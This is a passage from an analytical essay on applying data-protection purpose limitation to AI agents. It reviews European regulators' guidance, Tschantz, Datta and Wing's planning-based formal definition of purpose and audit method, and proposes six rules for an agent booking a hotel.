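If a website asks an agent to accept terms of use, the agent might consent on the user's behalf to the website processing data for its own purposes. The AEPD wants controls that prevent an agent from giving such consent automatically. Controllers must also watch for providers that reuse the data they receive, for example to retrain their models.

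The EDPS warns that responsibility may be unclear, leaving an "accountability gap" between developers, deploying organisations and users who give incorrect instructions. An organisation might try to fill this gap by making an employee approve the agent's actions, but the AEPD says such approval cannot replace the controller's own care in designing the activity and choosing the agent.

Most of this advice assumes that an organisation is using the agent. The AEPD excludes domestic use from its guide. The ICO doubts that members of the public could set up and update an agent's controls without help, so it emphasises suppliers' responsibility to provide suitable systems.

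### The Irish statement on private messages

In a statement on 4 December, the DPC (2026) addressed agents that people connect to their private accounts. It had discussed agents and similar personalised tools with several global technology companies, which it did not name, in the preceding weeks. It told them that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives the agent access "on an unprecedented scale" to some of a person's most private data. This also affects the people who write to that person, who probably do not know that the agent exists or that it may process their messages.

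Several of the companies had planned to train AI models on data that their agents or other tools extracted from private messages. The DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said that it does not comply with the GDPR. It obtained clear commitments from the companies not to do this, and will work to ensure that they keep them and take further action if necessary.

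The DPC took a less absolute position on special category data, such as information about health. It considers connecting agents to services that contain such data a significant risk, and told the companies not to use the data for training unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several companies have promised not to use it at all, but talks on this and other issues continue. The DPC also reminded people that they can opt out of model training. Opting out does little for someone whose message is in another person's mailbox, because the sender may never learn that an agent has read it.

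The dispute is about further processing. A user connects a mailbox so that the agent can find a booking or draft a reply, but a company trains a model on the messages to improve its own products. The DPC's statement did not work through the compatibility test or specify which provisions the training would breach. Most of the test's five factors seem to support its conclusion. The link between answering one person's email and improving a general model is weak, people expect private correspondence to stay private, and messages often contain sensitive details.

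A company could remove names before training and ask its users for consent. Removing names helps protect people, although the rest of a message may still identify its author. Consent is a weaker safeguard because users can agree only for themselves, not for a friend who described an illness in an email to them.

The commitments came out of talks between the DPC and companies, so no court has tested the DPC's view of the law. Its inquiry into X, which used European users' posts to train its Grok models, may provide a more formal answer on training. McCann FitzGerald lists purpose limitation among the subjects of that inquiry. But posts on a social network differ from private messages, so even a clear decision might not settle the question for agents.

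The DPC also limited its statement to training and set no rules for an agent's actions. An agent could read a whole mailbox to find one booking, or quote a friend's message to a hotel, without breaking the companies' commitments. The DPC and other European authorities are still assessing other problems with agents.

### Which advice is concrete enough to build from?

A developer could turn some of this advice into software fairly directly, although each measure leaves something for a person to decide.

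| Advice | What a developer could build | What someone must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know access (AEPD) | A list of approved tools and repositories for each activity | Which of them the activity needs |
| Divided memory (AEPD) | Separate stores with expiry dates | What counts as one activity |
| Rule of 2 (AEPD) | A check of the agent's settings before it runs | Which information is sensitive |
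| Human approval (AEPD, ICO) | A pause before payments, deletions or outgoing messages | Where to set the spending limit |
| No training on private messages (DPC) | A barrier between connected accounts and training data | Which communications are private |

Other advice mostly restates the law. The ICO tells organisations to have a clear purpose, process only the information they need for it and respect people's reasonable expectations, all of which the UK GDPR already required. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the ICO did not try to set out detailed mitigations at this stage. The EDPS's forecast identified risks without proposing rules. Even the AEPD's advice is sometimes general, such as its statement that an agent should collect only strictly necessary data.

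Most of the concrete measures apply to a whole activity, such as business travel, and someone has to configure them before the agent receives a particular task. The AEPD proposes automatic mechanisms that stop an agent when it deviates from its target, but does not explain how they would recognise a deviation. An agent with an approved mailbox tool, a separate memory for travel and a spending limit could still search ten years of email for a passport number.

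## When an action counts as being for a purpose

The AEPD's proposal to stop an agent that deviates from its target requires software that can identify which actions serve the target. Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem since the early 2000s, because hospitals, banks and website operators wanted software to check that their staff used personal data only for permitted purposes. Most early systems relied on labels.

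### Purpose labels

A label-based system attaches the name of a purpose to data, job roles or software, and compares the labels when someone asks for access. In purpose-based access control, which Byun and colleagues proposed in 2005, a hospital might label both its medical records and the role of physician "treatment". A physician could then open the records, but a clerk whose role was labelled only "billing" could not. *PuRBAC* is a similar design that assigns permissions to roles according to purpose.

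Other systems used labels differently. In a Hippocratic database, the person who requests data declares a purpose, and the software flags the request if it differs too much from earlier requests with the same declared purpose. Hayati and Abadi labelled program code and its inputs, so that a program would not compile if data labelled for one purpose could reach code labelled for another. Al-Fedaghi, and later Jafari and colleagues, labelled whole sequences of actions, so that a step could be acceptable in one procedure but not in another.

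Someone still has to decide whether a label is right. Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, criticised these systems for assuming that actions were already labelled correctly and for offering only intuition as a way to assign labels. A physician whose role is labelled "treatment" can open a neighbour's record out of curiosity, and the software will allow it because the labels match. Some hospitals accept this risk so that nobody has to wait for permission in an emergency, and look for abuses afterwards. To recognise an abuse, however, reviewers need a definition of purpose, which the labels do not provide.

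According to *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* (2013), most of the literature treated purposes as "opaque labels with little or no semantics". In *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015), De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise still found the meaning of purposes ambiguous in existing proposals. They offered a framework based on temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events.

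### Purpose as part of a plan

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) proposes that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. This definition depends on the plan, not on labels or the result, so an action can be for a purpose that it fails to achieve. A doctor who prescribes a drug that turns out not to work has still prescribed it for treatment.

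The paper's main example is a physician who works at a hospital and also owns a private practice, which has a new technique for finding bone damage in X-rays. The physician takes a patient's X-ray at the hospital and sends the medical record to the private practice for analysis. HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, allows this if it is for treatment. But the physician also earns money from the referral, so an auditor may suspect that profit was the real reason.

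Whether the referral was for a diagnosis depends on the circumstances. If the physician sent the record before taking the X-ray, it could not have been, because the practice can only analyse X-rays. If the X-ray had already made the problem obvious, the referral contributed nothing to the diagnosis.

An action can be for a purpose without being necessary for it. Tschantz and colleagues argued this with an example of two interchangeable specialists. Suppose the physician needs an outside opinion and either specialist could give it. Sending the record to either one is not necessary, because the physician could send it to the other. Yet the physician must choose one, and that referral is clearly for the diagnosis.

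They therefore used a weaker condition, non-redundancy, taken from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's work on causation. An action is redundant if the rest of the sequence, left unchanged, would achieve the goal just as well without it. A referral to one specialist passes because without it there would be no diagnosis. If the physician sends the record to two specialists when one opinion is enough, the extra referral is redundant. It would pass if a second opinion improved the diagnosis, since many purposes can be achieved to a greater or lesser degree.

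The legal necessity test is stricter than the planning definition because it also compares different ways of reaching the goal. Suppose two specialists would give equally good diagnoses, but one needs only the X-ray and the other wants the patient's entire file. The law favours the specialist who needs less data. Under the planning definition, either referral counts as being for treatment.

### The mathematical version

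Tschantz and colleagues expressed their definition with a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning when the results of actions are uncertain. It has five parts:

- a set of states, such as "X-ray taken, no diagnosis yet"
- a set of actions, such as sending the record or making a diagnosis
- the probability of each possible next state after an action
- a reward *r(s, a)*, which measures how much action *a* in state *s* advances the purpose
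- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less than immediate ones

A strategy *σ* selects one action for each state. Its value in state *s* is

*V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, σ(s)) V(σ, s′)*

where *P(s′ | s, σ(s))* is the probability that the selected action leads to state *s′*, and the sum covers all possible next states. In words, the value of a strategy is the reward it brings now plus the discounted average of what it will bring later. A strategy is optimal if no other strategy has a higher value in any state. To plan for treatment, in this model, is to follow a strategy that is optimal when the rewards measure only the quality of treatment.

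Discounting excludes most redundant actions, because an unnecessary step delays the reward, but it does not exclude those that come after the last reward. Once the physician has made the diagnosis, sending the record to the private practice again has a value of zero, the same as doing nothing, so ordinary optimisation allows either, even though the difference matters for the patient's privacy. Tschantz and colleagues therefore added a "stop" action with no reward and required the strategy to stop whenever nothing else has a positive value. They proved that at least one strategy always satisfies this requirement.

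Suppose, for example, that the discount factor is 0.9 and a diagnosis after a referral is worth 12. Sending the record brings no reward by itself and delays the diagnosis by one step.

| What the X-ray shows | Diagnose now | Refer, then diagnose | Can the referral be for treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is unclear | 6 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | Yes |
| The problem is obvious | 12 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | No |

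The referral can still be for treatment if the outside test sometimes fails. If the test works 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the patient without a diagnosis, the referral is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64. This is more than 6, so the referral is for treatment even when the test fails.

The answer can also depend on small differences in the numbers. If the physician's own diagnosis were worth 11, the referral would fail the test, even though it would make the diagnosis slightly better. With a discount factor of 0.95, the referral would be worth 11.4 and would pass. The auditor has to choose the discount factor and estimate the rewards, so using the model still requires judgement about medicine, but the auditor has to state that judgement in a form the physician can dispute.

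### Does this match what people mean?

Tschantz and colleagues tested their definition with an online survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They compared it with a rival assumption they found in several label-based systems, that an action is for a purpose only if it actually advances that purpose.

Participants read a hospital policy that allowed staff to share a patient's record with an outside specialist only to treat the patient. They then read four short stories about a case worker who shared a record. The case worker's sole goal was either to treat the patient or to reduce the hospital's costs, and the specialist either succeeded in treating the patient or did not. For each story, participants said whether the case worker had obeyed the policy.

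Of 207 completed surveys, Tschantz and colleagues excluded 20 because the participants had given two or more wrong answers to simple factual questions about the stories. The remaining 187 participants answered as follows:

| Case worker's goal | Treatment succeeded? | Obeyed the policy | Did not obey | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Yes | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Treat the patient | No | 95% | 4% | 1% |
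| Reduce costs | Yes | 24% | 71% | 5% |
| Reduce costs | No | 17% | 79% | 5% |

The two definitions give different answers for the middle two stories, and in both a clear majority of participants agreed with the planning definition. When the case worker's goal was to reduce costs, participants were somewhat more likely to think the case worker had obeyed if the patient recovered. This difference was statistically significant, but the case worker's goal had a much larger effect.

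This is good evidence that people judge purpose by plans more than by results, at least in this setting. But the stories explicitly described the case worker's plan, and Tschantz and colleagues acknowledged that this may have led participants to think about planning. The survey also used only one policy and gave each case worker a single goal. It did not test the more technical parts of the definition, such as whether people think a badly chosen action can still be for a purpose.

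### "Only for" and "not for"

Privacy policies restrict purposes in two main ways. An "only for" rule lists the permitted purposes and excludes all others. Bank of America's policy, for example, allowed employees to access customer information "for business purposes only". A "not for" rule prohibits a particular purpose without restricting others, as when Yahoo promised not to use the content of people's emails for marketing.

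Someone can obey a "not for" rule and still advance the prohibited purpose by accident. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) explain in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* that a physician who may not refer patients for profit only has to ignore profit when making the decision. The physician does not have to choose the least profitable treatment.

Purpose limitation resembles an "only for" rule, but the law also allows purposes compatible with the listed ones. An agent's task likewise permits compatible purposes that it does not state.

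### What an audit can prove

An auditor usually has a log of what the physician did, but no record of why. Tschantz and colleagues wrote a program that compares the log with what someone planning only for a given purpose would have done. The audit has four steps:

1. Build a model of the hospital in which the rewards measure only the purpose in question.
2. Calculate the highest value that anyone could achieve from each state.
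3. Check that the logged sequence of states and actions is possible in the model.
4. Check that each action was optimal in its state and was not redundant.

If the model is accurate and the log fails either check, nobody planning only for that purpose would have behaved this way. For example, when the X-ray shows an obvious problem and the physician still refers the patient, the referral fails the fourth step, so the physician has broken a rule that referrals must be only for treatment.

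When the X-ray is unclear, the referral passes, but this does not prove that the physician was thinking about the patient. Suppose each referral also earns the physician a profit worth 9. Someone interested only in money would send the record too, and the log would not reveal the difference. What the auditor can conclude therefore depends on the kind of rule:

| Rule | The log fits no optimal plan for the named purpose | The log fits such a plan |
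|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | The physician broke the rule | Inconclusive |
| Not for profit | The physician obeyed the rule | Inconclusive |

An auditor with limited time can combine the two tests. The most suspicious referrals make sense for profit but not for treatment. If treatment also explains a referral, the physician can plausibly deny any other motive, and an investigation is unlikely to achieve much.

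Tschantz and colleagues considered it "practically impossible" to prove that someone obeyed an "only for" rule, because another purpose could nearly always explain the same actions. But data protection law requires controllers to demonstrate their compliance. A controller can use a log to show that it behaved as if it had only the permitted purpose, and authorities may have to accept that. Tschantz and colleagues were not very troubled by this limit, since the physician would at least be "doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons". That is less reassuring if the physician also writes the log, because a physician who wants to refer a patient could record a clear X-ray as unclear.

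An AI agent may give the auditor more evidence, because language models often write out a plan before they act, and developers can save it. But the written plan may not accurately describe how the model chose its action. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) avoids questions of motive by defining intent as what the user asked for in a trusted message.

### From calculation to simple rules

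Motives are hard to prove, which is a reason to prevent conflicts of interest in advance. A hospital could ban referrals to a physician's own practice, or require a second opinion first. Tschantz and colleagues suggested that purpose might work best as guidance for writing such rules, with the formal definition used to judge whether the rules are good.

They applied this to a regional exchange that stores medical records for many patients. Physicians may read the records only for treatment, but it is unclear whether this lets them read the record of someone who might never become their patient. In the model, a physician with spare time can either read one person's record, which would help if that person came for treatment, or study medical literature, which would help with every patient.

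Tschantz and colleagues ran their audit program on simulated logs to find out when reading a record was a better choice than studying. If each person had a 1 in 100 chance of being the next patient, reading the record usually had to improve that person's treatment about 97 times as much as studying would. At a large hospital, where the chance was 1 in 10,000, it had to help about 9,700 times as much. Few managers would believe that a record could help so much, so the hospital could adopt a simple rule that physicians may read a record only if they have reason to think the person is much more likely than average to need care.

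The calculations were slow even though the models were small. On a laptop, an audit took up to 27 seconds when the physician remembered the last two actions. When the physician remembered three, the model had 625 states and an audit took about 4 to 70 minutes. Computers are faster now, but the number of states grows very quickly as models become more realistic. An agent's mailbox, calendar and web browser would have far too many states to list, so its developer would probably have to use simplified models or rules worked out beforehand.

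### Several purposes at once

Real people usually have more than one purpose, but many of these make no difference to an audit. The physician might have coffee between taking the X-ray and sending the record. The auditor can ignore the coffee break because it does not affect the diagnosis and the privacy policy does not cover it.

An action is for the purpose that the planner was considering when choosing it, even if an earlier decision for another purpose made the action necessary. Suppose Yahoo has promised not to contact children for marketing. It renames its games website because the new name is easier to market, then tells all users, including children, to update their bookmarks. Tschantz and colleagues did not think the message would break the promise, because Yahoo chose the name for marketing but contacted users only to provide good customer service.

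This approach fails when someone considers two purposes at once. For example, a man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. He would prefer to drive to either city because it is cheaper, but he does not have time to drive to both, so he flies to both. The conference in Washington will reimburse his travel only if he travels for the lecture.

The conference's auditor could object that the traveler would have driven to Washington if he had not also had the meeting in New York. His employer could object that a flight to Washington does nothing to get him to New York. One solution is to count each flight as being for both purposes, since he would not have taken either flight without both events. But then the conference would seem responsible for the flight to New York as well, which is implausible.

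Tschantz and colleagues thought the most natural description was that he flew to Washington for the lecture, under the constraint that he must not miss the meeting. Their model could not express this, and they left the problem for future work. AI agents often face similar combinations of purposes. An employee may want a convenient flight, while the company wants a cheap one and prefers a certain airline. If the agent compromises on an awkward connection, an auditor who tests that choice against only one of these purposes may wrongly conclude that the agent was not pursuing it.

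### Planners who make mistakes

The informal definition requires only that someone choose an action while planning for a purpose. The mathematical version also requires the plan to be optimal, which is a much higher standard. A physician who honestly misjudges an X-ray and makes an unnecessary referral is still trying to treat the patient, but fails an audit based on the mathematical version.

Under an "only for" rule, the auditor may accuse people who had the right purpose but planned badly. Under a "not for" rule, bad planning may instead lead the auditor to clear people who pursued the prohibited purpose. To catch these people, Tschantz and colleagues suggested looking for actions that advance the prohibited purpose to some extent but are not optimal for any permitted purpose.

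In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing listed four explanations for a failed audit. The person audited may have had another purpose, used prohibited information, understood the situation differently from the auditor, or planned badly. They thought each deserved investigation, though only the first two suggest misconduct.

A language model does not calculate an optimal strategy before each tool call. An agent looking for a hotel confirmation might open three irrelevant messages before finding the right one. Under a strict audit, all three could count as breaches, but most people would probably say the agent opened them for the trip. A practical test would have to allow a margin of error, but a generous margin would also permit actions that serve the task poorly and are very intrusive.

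### Serving a purpose and being permitted

The action that best serves a purpose may still be one that nobody should take. Tschantz and colleagues gave the example of an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing and can choose among three advertisements. The first is worth 9 for a woman and 3 for a man, the second is worth 3 for a woman and 9 for a man, and the third is worth 7 for everyone.

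The most effective plan is to look up the visitor's gender and then show the matching advertisement, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 with a discount factor of 0.9. Looking up the gender is therefore for marketing under the planning definition, and the network has promised not to do it.

Tschantz and colleagues work out what the network may do instead by treating "female" and "male" as the same observation in the model. The network then has to plan as if it could not learn the visitor's gender. If women and men are equally likely to visit, each advertisement aimed at one gender is worth 6 on average, so the network should show everyone the neutral advertisement.

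Even this restriction is hard to audit. If the network had two equally good neutral advertisements, it could show one to women and the other to men. Each choice would look optimal by itself, so an auditor would have to compare many visitors to notice that the network was using gender. Since using gender this way would not make the advertising more effective, Tschantz and colleagues argued that the network must be doing it for some purpose other than marketing.

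The planning definition can also reject the more considerate of two actions. Suppose the agent booking the Lisbon trip needs a passport number, and the completed booking is worth 10. The agent can search ten years of email and book in the next step, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Or it can ask the employee, wait one step for a reply and then book, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. An audit using this definition would count searching the email as being for the trip, but not asking the employee, because asking is slower.

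A developer could correct this by giving the search a penalty of 5 for the intrusion. The search would then be worth 4, and asking would be the better plan. With a penalty of only 0.5, the agent would still search the mailbox. The instruction to book a trip does not determine how large the penalty should be, just as Meta's advertising goal did not determine how much intrusion it justified.

The developer could also remove the search from the agent's possible actions, so that no reward can justify it. The advertising network's promise similarly ruled out considering gender, however useful it was. The developer would then need a reason to prohibit this search but allow one for a flight confirmation in the same mailbox. Both searches are for the trip, so the reason must be something else, such as what the messages contain or what the employee would expect.

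## Turning the legal tests into rules for an agent

The compatibility test already considers what data reveal and what people would expect someone to do with them. A developer who needs a reason to allow one mailbox search and prohibit another could therefore start from the law. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A controller and an agent both need a boundary that somebody has to work out from a short statement of aim.
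2. In both cases the boundary must let through ordinary steps that nobody listed.
3. Data protection law has a method for drawing such a boundary, and authorities and courts have used it for decades.
4. The differences between controllers and agents change the details of this method but not its structure.

If all four are true, it makes sense to adapt the legal tests instead of inventing new ones.

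### The argument for the transfer

People rarely list every step when they assign a task. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks for a delivery by 9 a.m. without explaining how to make it. In another of its examples, an agent that has to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake buys a plane ticket to Japan to get the ingredients. The ticket serves the stated aim, so the wording alone does not rule it out. A controller's statement of purpose likewise leaves open which steps are allowed.

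A rule that allowed only listed steps would make agents nearly useless, because the user would have to write out the whole plan. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for its models, OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. The Article 29 Working Party took a similar view of customary uses, such as the vegetable retailer's weekly payments.

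The third premise needs a qualification, because authorities have applied the legal method to many real disputes with varying results, and long use does not prove that it is reliable. The law still provides a fairly complete list of questions and a set of worked examples. If a developer instead asked a language model whether the user would mind, the model would have to choose the relevant considerations itself.

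Most of the doubt concerns the last premise. An agent does more than process data, and the person it works for usually wrote the task. These differences affect what the rules must account for and who can give permission, but the questions stay largely the same. Timing looks like a bigger obstacle. An article in the National Law Review argues that an autonomous agent reasons in real time and "cannot pause mid-execution" to assess compatibility.

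This objection is mistaken for tool calls, because the software that carries out each call can hold it for a second or a day. The objection is stronger for inferences. A model that has read someone's calendar may conclude that the person is ill without making another tool call, so there is nothing to hold. A developer can still stop the agent from saving or sending the conclusion. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that works this way. If a user has opted out, the tool still infers facts about their health and money from searches for drug side effects or food benefits, but it discards those facts before saving them to a profile.

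### Scholars who apply legal methods to AI

Several recent works propose using legal interpretation to guide AI systems. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares language models to judges. A judge extends the pattern of earlier cases to a new one, much as a model extends the patterns in its training data. When several extensions fit equally well, both need some further basis for choosing. Caputo looks for it in Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges should choose the reading that fits the law's underlying principles, and in Cass Sunstein's emphasis on analogies with decided cases.

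*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides the wider field of legal alignment into three lines of research: making AI systems comply with the content of the law, adapting legal methods of interpretation to guide their decisions, and using legal institutions as a blueprint for designing systems people can trust. Turning purpose limitation into rules for agents would combine the last two.

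*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether legal techniques make language models' answers more consistent when they apply rules. One technique is to tell every model to use the same method of interpretation, and another is to rewrite the rule until different methods lead to similar results.

None of these three works takes purpose limitation as its model. Caputo draws on theories of judging, and He and colleagues draw on the interpretation of American statutes. Kolt and colleagues suggest borrowing legal structures including agency law, a trustee-like duty of loyalty and shareholder rights. Some of the works discuss "purposivism", which means reading a law in light of its purpose and has little to do with a company's purpose in collecting data.

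Privacy research uses purpose limitation directly. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) counts it as a violation if an agent uses information for an incompatible purpose, sends it to an inappropriate recipient or exceeds what the task requires. This definition combines purpose limitation and data minimisation with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions for passing it on. For example, a postal address belongs in a delivery order but not in a question to product support.

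Two articles from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, apply purpose limitation to companies that deploy agents. In *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI*, Keivan Navaie, an engineering professor and former ICO adviser, proposes software that checks compatibility whenever an agent tries to expand its goal. Navaie does not explain how the software would weigh the factors. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber focuses on deciding in advance which data an agent needs, such as a supplier's risk score rather than its full litigation files.

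Kochar and colleagues come closest to turning the legal tests into rules for an agent. They argue that data minimisation has worked poorly on the web partly because companies define their own purposes broadly, for instance as "improving services". With an agent, the user's task can set the limit instead. They also cover decisions that are not about data, such as whether an agent may make a purchase without asking.

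### Six rules for booking a hotel

Suppose an employee tells an assistant, "Book me a hotel for the Lisbon conference, under €600." The assistant is an AI agent with access to the employee's mail, calendar and contacts, and to a payment card. It could apply these rules in order:

| Rule | Legal test it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Restate the task until it excludes something | Purpose specification |
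| 2. Allow steps that are customary for the task | The Working Party's category of obviously compatible uses |
| 3. Weigh other steps by link, context, sensitivity, consequences and safeguards | Compatibility test |
| 4. Choose the least intrusive means that is sufficient | Necessity test |
| 5. End access when the task ends | Limit on storage |
| 6. Ask the principal if the result is unclear | Consent to a new purpose |

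The assistant could restate the task as "Reserve one room for the employee near the venue, for the nights the conference requires, at a total price under €600, and send the employee the confirmation." This excludes flights, restaurant bookings and changes to meetings, and gives the task a clear end point. It also shows what the short instruction left unclear, since the employee might have meant €600 a night and might want to arrive the evening before. If the assistant can find a good room for less than €600 in total, it can treat that as the limit for the whole stay without asking.

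A controller writes its own purpose, but an agent that restates the user's instruction could widen its mandate by adding a broad phrase such as "and arrange anything else needed for a comfortable stay". The restatement must therefore only narrow the instruction. Zhu and Wang build a similar restriction into their authorisation system, which derives a temporary record of permitted effects from the user's message. The record can reduce the agent's existing permissions but never add to them. Text in an attachment or a web page cannot change the record, so a hotel's email could not authorise the assistant to book an airport transfer.

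**Customary steps.** Agents have few settled customs, so the best substitute is what a competent human assistant would do, as in the AEPD's comparison. How an agent carries out a step matters as well as the type of step. An assistant would normally look up the conference invitation, but would not read every message from the organiser since 2016.

**Weighing other steps.** The five factors need more changes because they were written for data:

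- The link is between the proposed step and the restated task. If there is none, the assistant refuses the step, whatever the safeguards. This follows the stricter reading of the *Digi* judgment.
- The context includes what the employee expects and, separately, what other people expect whose messages or details the step would use.
- Sensitivity covers the cost of an action and whether anyone can reverse it, as well as the type of data.
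- The consequences for the employee and for other people also count separately.
- Safeguards include preparing a draft instead of sending a message, or choosing a booking that the employee can cancel.

A controller's use of data is either compatible or incompatible. The assistant has a third option, which is to ask.

**The least intrusive sufficient means.** The legal principles apply cumulatively, so this rule also covers customary steps. An agent should have less freedom than a controller to reject a gentler method because it works less well, since a slightly better result could otherwise justify almost any search. Let *Q(a)* be how well a method *a* performs the task, *q* the standard the task sets, and *I(a)* how intrusive the method is. The assistant looks for the method with the smallest *I(a)* among those that satisfy

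*Q(a) ≥ q*

Unlike the standard Biega and colleagues proposed, *q* comes from the restated task, so it stays the same however much data the assistant could read. If a public booking site offers a suitable room for €560, the assistant has no reason to search the mailbox for a discount code that might reduce the price to €540. Ranking options by how intrusive they are is often enough, even though nobody can measure intrusion exactly. For example, reading one message is less intrusive than reading a hundred.

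**Ending access.** For an agent, the rule Digi broke by keeping its test database must cover passwords, connections and scheduled jobs as well as stored data. Webber recommends revoking access as soon as the agent has fulfilled the purpose. In the strictest setting Kochar and colleagues describe, the user has to invoke or install the agent again before it can act again.

Current products have looser limits. In October 2026 Kochar and colleagues examined the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies. Even the modes described as temporary kept conversations for fixed periods of 24 hours in Perplexity, 72 hours in Gemini and 30 days in Claude. In the hotel example, the agent's access could end when the employee receives the confirmation. Cancelling or extending the stay would be a new task with new access.

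**Asking the principal.** Consent lets a controller skip the compatibility test, but an agent should ask for it last, because an assistant that asked about everything would save the employee little work. Kolt and colleagues note that agency law can also require a human agent to seek clarification. OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. If the employee does not reply, Kochar and colleagues would have the agent leave the decision open or decline to act, rather than treat silence as agreement.

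### Eight actions

The rules give these results for the hotel booking:

| Proposed action | Result | What could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the conference invitation | Allow | Model, then code |
| Check the calendar for that week | Allow | Code, once the dates are known |
| Search old mail for a loyalty number | Disputed | Model or employee |
| Give the hotel the employee's name and dates | Allow | Code |
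| Pay for a non-refundable room | Disputed | Employee |
| Tell a colleague the dates | Depends on the reason | Model or employee |
| Open a credit account for a discount | Refuse unless the employee agrees | Code stops it, employee decides |
| Keep the passport number for next time | Refuse unless the employee agrees | Code |

The invitation is the obvious place to find the dates and venue. The calendar may show that the employee has to leave a day early, but the assistant does not need to see appointments in other months. The hotel cannot hold a room without a name and dates. *It Takes Two* (2026), on training models to respect contextual integrity, gives a similar example in which an agent booking a hotel may share the guest's name, check-in date and preference for an ocean view suite, but not a document number, because the number is unrelated to the booking.

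**The loyalty number.** Careful readers who accept the same facts and rules could still disagree about whether the assistant should search for the loyalty number, because they have different views of the standard of service the employee asked for. One would say that any good assistant fills in the number, so looking for it is customary. Another would say that the hotel accepts bookings without one, and that a search could bring up bills from private holidays. The assistant could avoid the search by leaving the field blank and mentioning in its final message that the employee can add the number at check-in. If it does search, it should look only at messages from that hotel chain.

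The answer may also differ from one employee to another. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) considers a restaurant that asks for a phone number to complete a reservation. Sharing the number fits general norms, but someone who has often refused to share personal data might object. Data protection law relies on the expectations of a reasonable person, partly because a company with a million customers cannot consult each of them about every use. A personal assistant has one principal and can learn from that person's earlier answers, at least about matters that affect nobody else.

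Suppose one suitable room costs €540 and the employee cannot cancel it, while another costs €590 with free cancellation. The fourth rule favours the refundable room because it is sufficient and easier to undo. A reader who thinks first of the company's money might still prefer to save €50, and the instruction "under €600" allows either room. In a travel prototype built by Kochar and colleagues, users decide whether the agent may act alone for each type of action, such as buying a non-refundable ticket or sending passport details to an airline. If they have not decided, the agent must ask.

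If a colleague who manages a group rate needs the dates to reserve a room, telling them is part of the booking. The assistant should send only the dates, not the whole calendar entry or the price of other hotels. If the colleague is just curious, telling them does not help with the booking. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that fixed filters cannot handle such cases, because a detail that is fine to share with a close friend may be risky to share with a manager. The agent has to judge how much information the message needs to achieve its aim.

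The harder case is a colleague who wants to share a taxi from the airport. The task was to book a hotel, and the employee may have reasons for travelling alone, though some readers would see sharing a taxi as ordinary coordination between people on the same trip. The assistant can draft a reply and leave the employee to send it.

Opening a hotel credit account to save a few euros is easy to reject. The case is harder if the budget is €600, every suitable room costs at least €640, and the account's 10% discount reduces the price to €576. Opening the account is then the only way to complete the task within the budget, so no less intrusive means is sufficient. That necessity does not make the action part of the mandate, and it should still fail the weighing because the application would send details of the employee's income to a lender and create a financial relationship that outlasts the trip.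 The assistant should report that it found no suitable room under €600 without the account, and let the employee choose between a larger budget, a hotel further away and the account.

Some hotels have to record guests' identity documents, but the employee can usually show a passport on arrival. If an online form requires the passport number earlier, the assistant can use it once. Keeping it for another trip is a separate purpose and adds risk, because a later attack on the assistant could expose the number. The employee can still choose to store it for convenience, ideally in a password manager that the assistant cannot open without permission.

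### What code can check

Code can check an amount, a recipient, a date range or an expiry time. In the hotel example, a program could block any payment over €600, any search outside the approved folders, and any credit application. It could also cancel the assistant's access when the confirmation arrives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends permissions that fit the current task and change as the task develops. An agent would need explicit authorisation to exceed those permissions, even if its general permissions were broader.

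These checks are only as accurate as the restatement they use. Zhu and Wang therefore separate two guarantees. If every action passes through the checks, their system can guarantee that a request never gives an agent more power than the organisation's fixed policy allows. Keeping the agent within what the user asked for also requires interpreting the request correctly. If the assistant wrongly records the budget as €6,000, the program will approve a €5,000 suite.

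A developer can reduce this risk by dividing a task into stages. In Zhu and Wang's example, a user wants an agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete whichever one the user approves. The agent first receives permission only to read and summarise, then receives permission to delete one record after the user has selected it. Similarly, the assistant could search for hotels without access to the card, then receive permission to pay one hotel a fixed sum once it has chosen a room.

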